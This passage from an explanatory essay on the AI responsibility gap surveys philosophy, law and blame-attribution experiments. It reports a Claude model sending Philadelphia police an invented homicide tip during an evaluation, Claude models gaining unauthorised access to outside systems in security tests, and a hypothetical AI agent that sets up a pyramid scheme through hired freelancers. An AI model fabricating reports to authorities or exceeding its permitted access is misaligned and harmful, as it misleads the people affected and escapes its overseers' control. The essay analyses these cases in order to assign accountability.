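An obvious difficulty with putting the practice first is that young children would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Defenders usually reply that a response must also be fitting. But then it is not enough that people can extend their practices to machines, or that they already do, as the experiments Oimann and Tollon mention suggest. Resenting a lift would also have to be fitting, and the lift does not understand the executive's complaint.

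Tigard's better candidate is the demand for reasons, since a machine can produce some kind of explanation. But as the philosopher Maximilian Kiener describes it, answering for an action means giving the reasons that seemed to the agent to justify it. A record showing that the lifts stayed away because of traffic in previous weeks gives a cause, which is closer to a witness's report than to an answer.

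The explanations that makers and users can give can take the place of blame only where no one deserved blame in the first place. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame expresses the justified anger of victims, strengthens commitment to shared norms, discourages people from doing the same again and sometimes leads to compensation. Some of this can be achieved without blame, since an explanation followed by a repair can prevent a repetition, and an insurer can pay the victim. But if a surgeon operated while drunk, her patient would still have a grievance even after a complete and honest explanation. If she was sober and careful, an explanation and an expression of regret may be all that the patient can fairly ask for. Tigard is right that a good deal of responsibility remains in such cases, but no one is culpable.

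### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, also denies that there is a gap, but expects nothing of machines. Kiener argues that a person is "strictly" answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. The model is a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not culpable, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

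Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver sees no reason to hit pedestrians and has no cause to drive differently in future. Kiener replies with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason someone fails to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took all the care he should have, but the accident he was guarding against happened anyway, and answering to the child's parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver should do, but admits that it is not conclusive. A critic could agree that the driver should talk to the parents but call this decency rather than responsibility.

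With AI, many people can be in the lorry driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up on clear roads, but it sometimes mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. In a more realistic case, so are the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who played a part. Each person's obligation to answer is no weaker because others share it, though people who contributed more may have a stronger one. An engineer whose faulty backup system never switched on is not answerable for the crash, because she did not contribute to it.

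Kiener concludes that responsibility for AI is abundant, and that this creates a dilemma. Nobody can call hundreds of people to answer, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One possible solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility, which gives others permission to turn to her, so that they do not wrong her by choosing her. This defends the general who signs a "blank check" better than Champagne and Tonkens did, because if she is already answerable for the weapon, her signature does not have to create responsibility from nothing.

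The dilemma would be severe if the many people faced punishment, but it is milder when they only owe an answer. An investigator can question thirty engineers and publish one account, and it is no great injustice to ask an innocent person what she did. Strict answerability also helps with the doctor who cannot explain her program's diagnosis. She owes her patient an answer, and she can say why she relied on the program, how well it did in tests and what she checked herself. Her answer is still poorer than a colleague's would be, because it does not tell the patient why the program classified him as ill.

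Kiener knows that some readers will think the gap in blame remains, and asks why anyone needs to fill it. The absence of a culprit doesn't by itself create a gap, just as it doesn't when lightning strikes. Kiener thinks a fair system for making people answer would remove the need for a further practice of blame, except where the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This is compatible with what Matthias said about blame, since an AI accident can leave dozens of people answerable and none of them culpable.

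### Whether a gap in blame does harm

John Danaher argued in 2016 that the need for someone to blame is partly psychological. People have a strong desire to punish someone for harm, and as robots cause more harm, people will increasingly find no suitable target. Danaher called this a "retribution gap" and noted that the frustrated desire may lead people to look for a scapegoat. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. Even if so, they can still cause trouble, but the remedy is then to protect innocent engineers from public anger, not to find somebody to blame.

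By 2022, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher had come to welcome some gaps. In a tragic choice, serious moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally. According to Danaher, people deal with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by choosing and living with the burden, or by leaving the decision to someone else. That other person would then bear the burden, but a machine could spare everyone from it, provided people accept that no one is responsible for the result.

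But a doctor who gives the ventilator to one of two equal patients is not culpable anyway, because either choice was permissible. She is more like Williams's lorry driver, left with regret and a duty to face the family. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, notes that Danaher distinguishes several kinds of gap, including one in which nobody can give a public account of the harm. A machine that spares the doctor by opening that kind of gap leaves the family without an explanation. The hospital can prevent this by explaining why it uses the machine and how it ranks patients, but then somebody has to choose the ranking, which is a tragic choice too. The machine still brings some relief, because choosing a general rule in advance is easier to bear than choosing between two people in their beds.

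Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, puts the burden of proof on those who find gaps alarming, arguing that they have not made clear when gaps occur or why anyone should worry about them. He rejects both the claim that gaps have bad consequences and Sparrow's claim that they make a weapon unlawful under the ethics of war. Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025), in *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic*, accepts that no one is responsible for some harms, but argues that current AI raises no concern about responsibility that older technologies did not.

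The most serious consequence would be carelessness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more often designers, regulators and users can legitimately escape blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm. They give no evidence about how such people actually behave. But people can legitimately escape blame only if they took proper care, so an engineer who wants to avoid blame if her robot dog hurts a child has a strong reason to give it a speed limit.

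The warning is more convincing where nobody can tell who was careful. If a car contains the work of ten companies and no one can reconstruct which of them skipped a test, the careless company escapes blame along with the other nine, and its managers may count on that. This is an epistemic gap in Veluwenkamp's sense, because someone is culpable but can't be identified. Blame also gives people no reason to do more than the accepted standard requires, even when a little extra effort would save lives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want technology companies to develop a culture of responsibility like aviation's safety culture, so that engineers look for dangers that no one would blame them for missing.

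## How law and policy assign responsibility

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without deciding that anyone deserved blame for it. It can also acquit someone who was careless, because many crimes require intent. Legal responsibility therefore does not always match moral blame, and someone may be culpable for a harm even when the law holds no one responsible.

Official texts rarely refer to the philosophers. The United Nations principles on autonomous weapons, the European Union's new rules on defective products and a Californian statute on AI all deal with the problem Matthias described, but none cites him.

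### War crimes without a criminal

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made a legal argument parallel to Sparrow's. An officer who orders or intends an unlawful killing is guilty of it, whatever weapon she uses. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she is also guilty if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, as Steven Green did, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. They concluded that a commander would usually escape conviction unless she meant the weapon to kill unlawfully. Civil suits were little more likely to succeed, since American law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad immunity. They therefore called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

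The legal gap is wider than the moral one. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded town, hoping it won't harm civilians, may not be guilty of a war crime even though she is clearly to blame. Lawmakers could cover her case by making reckless deployment an offence. This would not cover Sparrow's harder case, in which the commander was careful, but convicting a careful commander would be unjust.

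Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle makes more sense as a demand that states use only weapons for which a human can answer, because, as Sparrow would point out, requiring humans to remain responsible does not make any of them culpable. In 2023 the member states asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group must do so by consensus, so a single state can block a text that all the others accept.

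### Payment without fault

Strict liability does not require culpability. European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and AI systems. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

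Suppose a company sells Matthias's robot dog in Europe under the new rules, and the dog learns to gallop and injures a child. The parents must prove that the dog was defective, that the child was hurt and that the defect caused the injury, but they do not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to one of the directive's explanatory passages, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, so arguing that the dog taught itself to gallop would do little to help the company.

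The parents might still be unable to show what was wrong with a neural network. If they have a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the dog was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that the dog was likely defective or that a defect likely caused the injury. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

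There are good reasons to move the loss from the child's family to the company, even if the company did nothing wrong and every engineer took proper care. The company chose the design and earns money from the dogs, and it can spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers through prices or insurance.

Some victims will still receive no compensation. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so the executive on the 34th floor could not use it to recover the cost of his missed meeting. A machine can also do harm without being defective. A cancer program that raises an occasional false alarm may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so victims can be left to bear the loss from unforeseeable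 harm even under strict liability. Member states may restrict this defence.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what a system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A patient who wants to sue a clinic for using an AI program carelessly therefore still relies mainly on national law.

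California took a narrower step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person was at fault. If a lift's software stopped serving the 34th floor, the lift company could not argue that the software had acted autonomously, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected the fault. AB 316 does not create strict liability. The court still has to ask what the defendant could have foreseen and done, which is also the right question about the driver with epilepsy.

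### Crimes that nobody intended

A criminal conviction condemns a person as well as punishing them, and it usually requires a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which takes the term "responsibility gap" from Matthias, examines what this means for AI agents, mainly under UK law.

In one example, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through a freelancing site to register a company and organise meetings. The AI agent is not a legal person, the user and the developer never intended a crime, and the freelancers may each have seen only a harmless task. English law calls people in the freelancers' position innocent agents. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. She knew nothing about the poison, so the court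 held Saunders responsible and convicted him of murder. The pyramid scheme has no equivalent of Saunders, because behind the freelancers there are only a piece of software and a user who wanted to get rich.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* works through five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired helper. Of the 20 results, it counts one as clear liability, ten as depending on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine as no liability. These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because the AI agent accounts for five of the nine, and a gap opens only if every human in a scenario escapes liability. In another scenario, a user hides his identity by technical means. If he asked for the crime, he is guilty of it, and the only gap is that the police can't find out who he is.

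The pyramid scheme is harder to dismiss because, as people learn how agents misbehave, a user who gives one a credit card and an open-ended order to make money will be less able to plead ignorance. But ordinary carelessness is seldom a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes an English court that required "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it deserved punishment, and a user who carelessly starts a fraud has endangered nobody's life. She may be culpable and liable to pay without having committed a crime.

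One proposed reform is strict criminal liability for users and helpers who take commonly known risks, and for developers whose agents endanger society. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* draws on the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm it does even if the keeper was not at fault. But that Act deals with compensation, whereas convicting a user without showing fault would brand her as a wrongdoer when she may not be one. UK law already allows conviction without proof of fault for some offences, such as pollution by chemical companies, and the objection is weaker against a fine on a large company than against a prison sentence for someone who delegated her errands to an AI agent.

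Another proposal would still require fault, but courts could find it in the organisation as a whole. Australian judges have inferred a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. On this approach, a developer that released agents without serious testing could be found reckless even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. This would help with the problem of many hands without making careful companies liable.

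### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a message to a website where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene. The model had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found the false tip in the website's records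 only after Anthropic told them about it. They confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

A person who invented such a sighting would be culpable, so this is a responsibility gap unless some human is responsible. Probably nobody at Anthropic foresaw a false murder tip. But anyone who sends a model to random web pages with orders to perform tasks can expect it to find forms and put made-up information into them. Staff could have given it copies of the pages instead of the live sites. Culpability depends on whether they could foresee this general kind of harm, so the people who designed the test were probably careless, though only mildly, since they had prohibited several worse things and the result was one piece of spam. An outsider can't tell which of them wrote the instructions and which approved them. Criminal law probably wouldn't apply to any of them, because lying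 to the police is normally a crime only for someone who knows the information is false, and no human knew about the tip.

Anthropic explained itself, but late. It discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or 8 October by its own, and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before anyone at the company knew, so the complaint is mostly about poor monitoring. Anthropic's explanation, which Bot Mutiny quotes, is that the model seems to have been producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it adds that this view may change. That explains the model's behaviour, but the people who let it act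 on live websites and did not notice the tip for ten weeks also owe the police an explanation of their own conduct.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are owed those reasons even if nobody was at fault. It extends Kiener's strict answerability to whoever sets an AI agent to work, because that person had the chance to take precautions beforehand. An agent that handles dozens of messages an hour would be useless if its owner had to approve each one, so Baum and colleagues want her to set rules, values and conditions for calling in a human before it starts, and to inspect its records and revise the rules afterwards. The kinds of failure they distinguish include failures of specification and failures of inspection. The Philadelphia test had both, since the rules left out forms and nobody found the tip until autumn.

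The police department met part of its duty of public accountability by announcing what its records showed. Anthropic, as a private company, has no such duty. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but it carried out the investigation itself. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was encouraged that the company had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but said they showed the need for independent verification. A briefing alone also does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

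The duty to prevent the tip fell mainly on Anthropic, which had chosen the task, the model and the connection to the internet. The police said that technology companies must take "all appropriate steps" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic afterwards turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also reports that Anthropic built tools that, in the company's own tests, blocked every case it had described.

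Whether Anthropic should have acted sooner depends partly on what it knew by July. Less than three weeks before it found the tip, it had published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), about four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of these had happened in January, but the company did not identify it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic considers the police tip much less severe than a break-in, so a search for break-ins could easily have missed it. No person can read through this many records, so a company that wants to fulfil its duty has to decide in advance which kinds of harm to look for, including minor ones.

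### Where people place the blame

News headlines about Philadelphia presented Claude as the sender of the tip. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people divide blame in a similar case. Their British and American participants read about a user and an AI system that got money by hacking into bank accounts, then rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. In a first experiment with 50 people, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. Participants gave the AI 78 points and the user 45.

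A second experiment, with about 160 people in three groups, varied how much the user had decided. The effect size in the table is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| To get money | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
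| Neither; the AI chose to seek power and money | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

Blame shifted to the AI once it chose the method, but hardly changed when it also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, and participants judged the human more of a cause than the AI even when both did the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI stayed the same.

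When people cannot tell which member of a team made a mistake, they seem to hold a human more responsible if the other member is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Each participant read about a two-member bank lending team that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI. The difference was 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large. It appeared both when participants judged someone else and when they imagined being the human.

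The two sets of results are compatible. In the hacking story, participants knew that the AI had picked the illegal method. In the bank story, nobody knew who had erred. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act, which statistically accounted for the extra responsibility they placed on the human. Nyilasy's team did not register its plans in advance, and both teams used short invented stories, so the size of the effect in a real office or courtroom is uncertain.

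Danaher expected people to find no suitable target for their anger at what robots do. Participants in the hacking study readily found a target, but it was a program, which cannot deserve punishment if Sparrow is right. Such intuitions matter for the law because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense. But common sense can be unfair. A court that followed participants' intuitions about the bank stories would hold a loan officer more responsible simply because her colleague was a machine, even though nothing in the stories suggested that the human had made the mistake.
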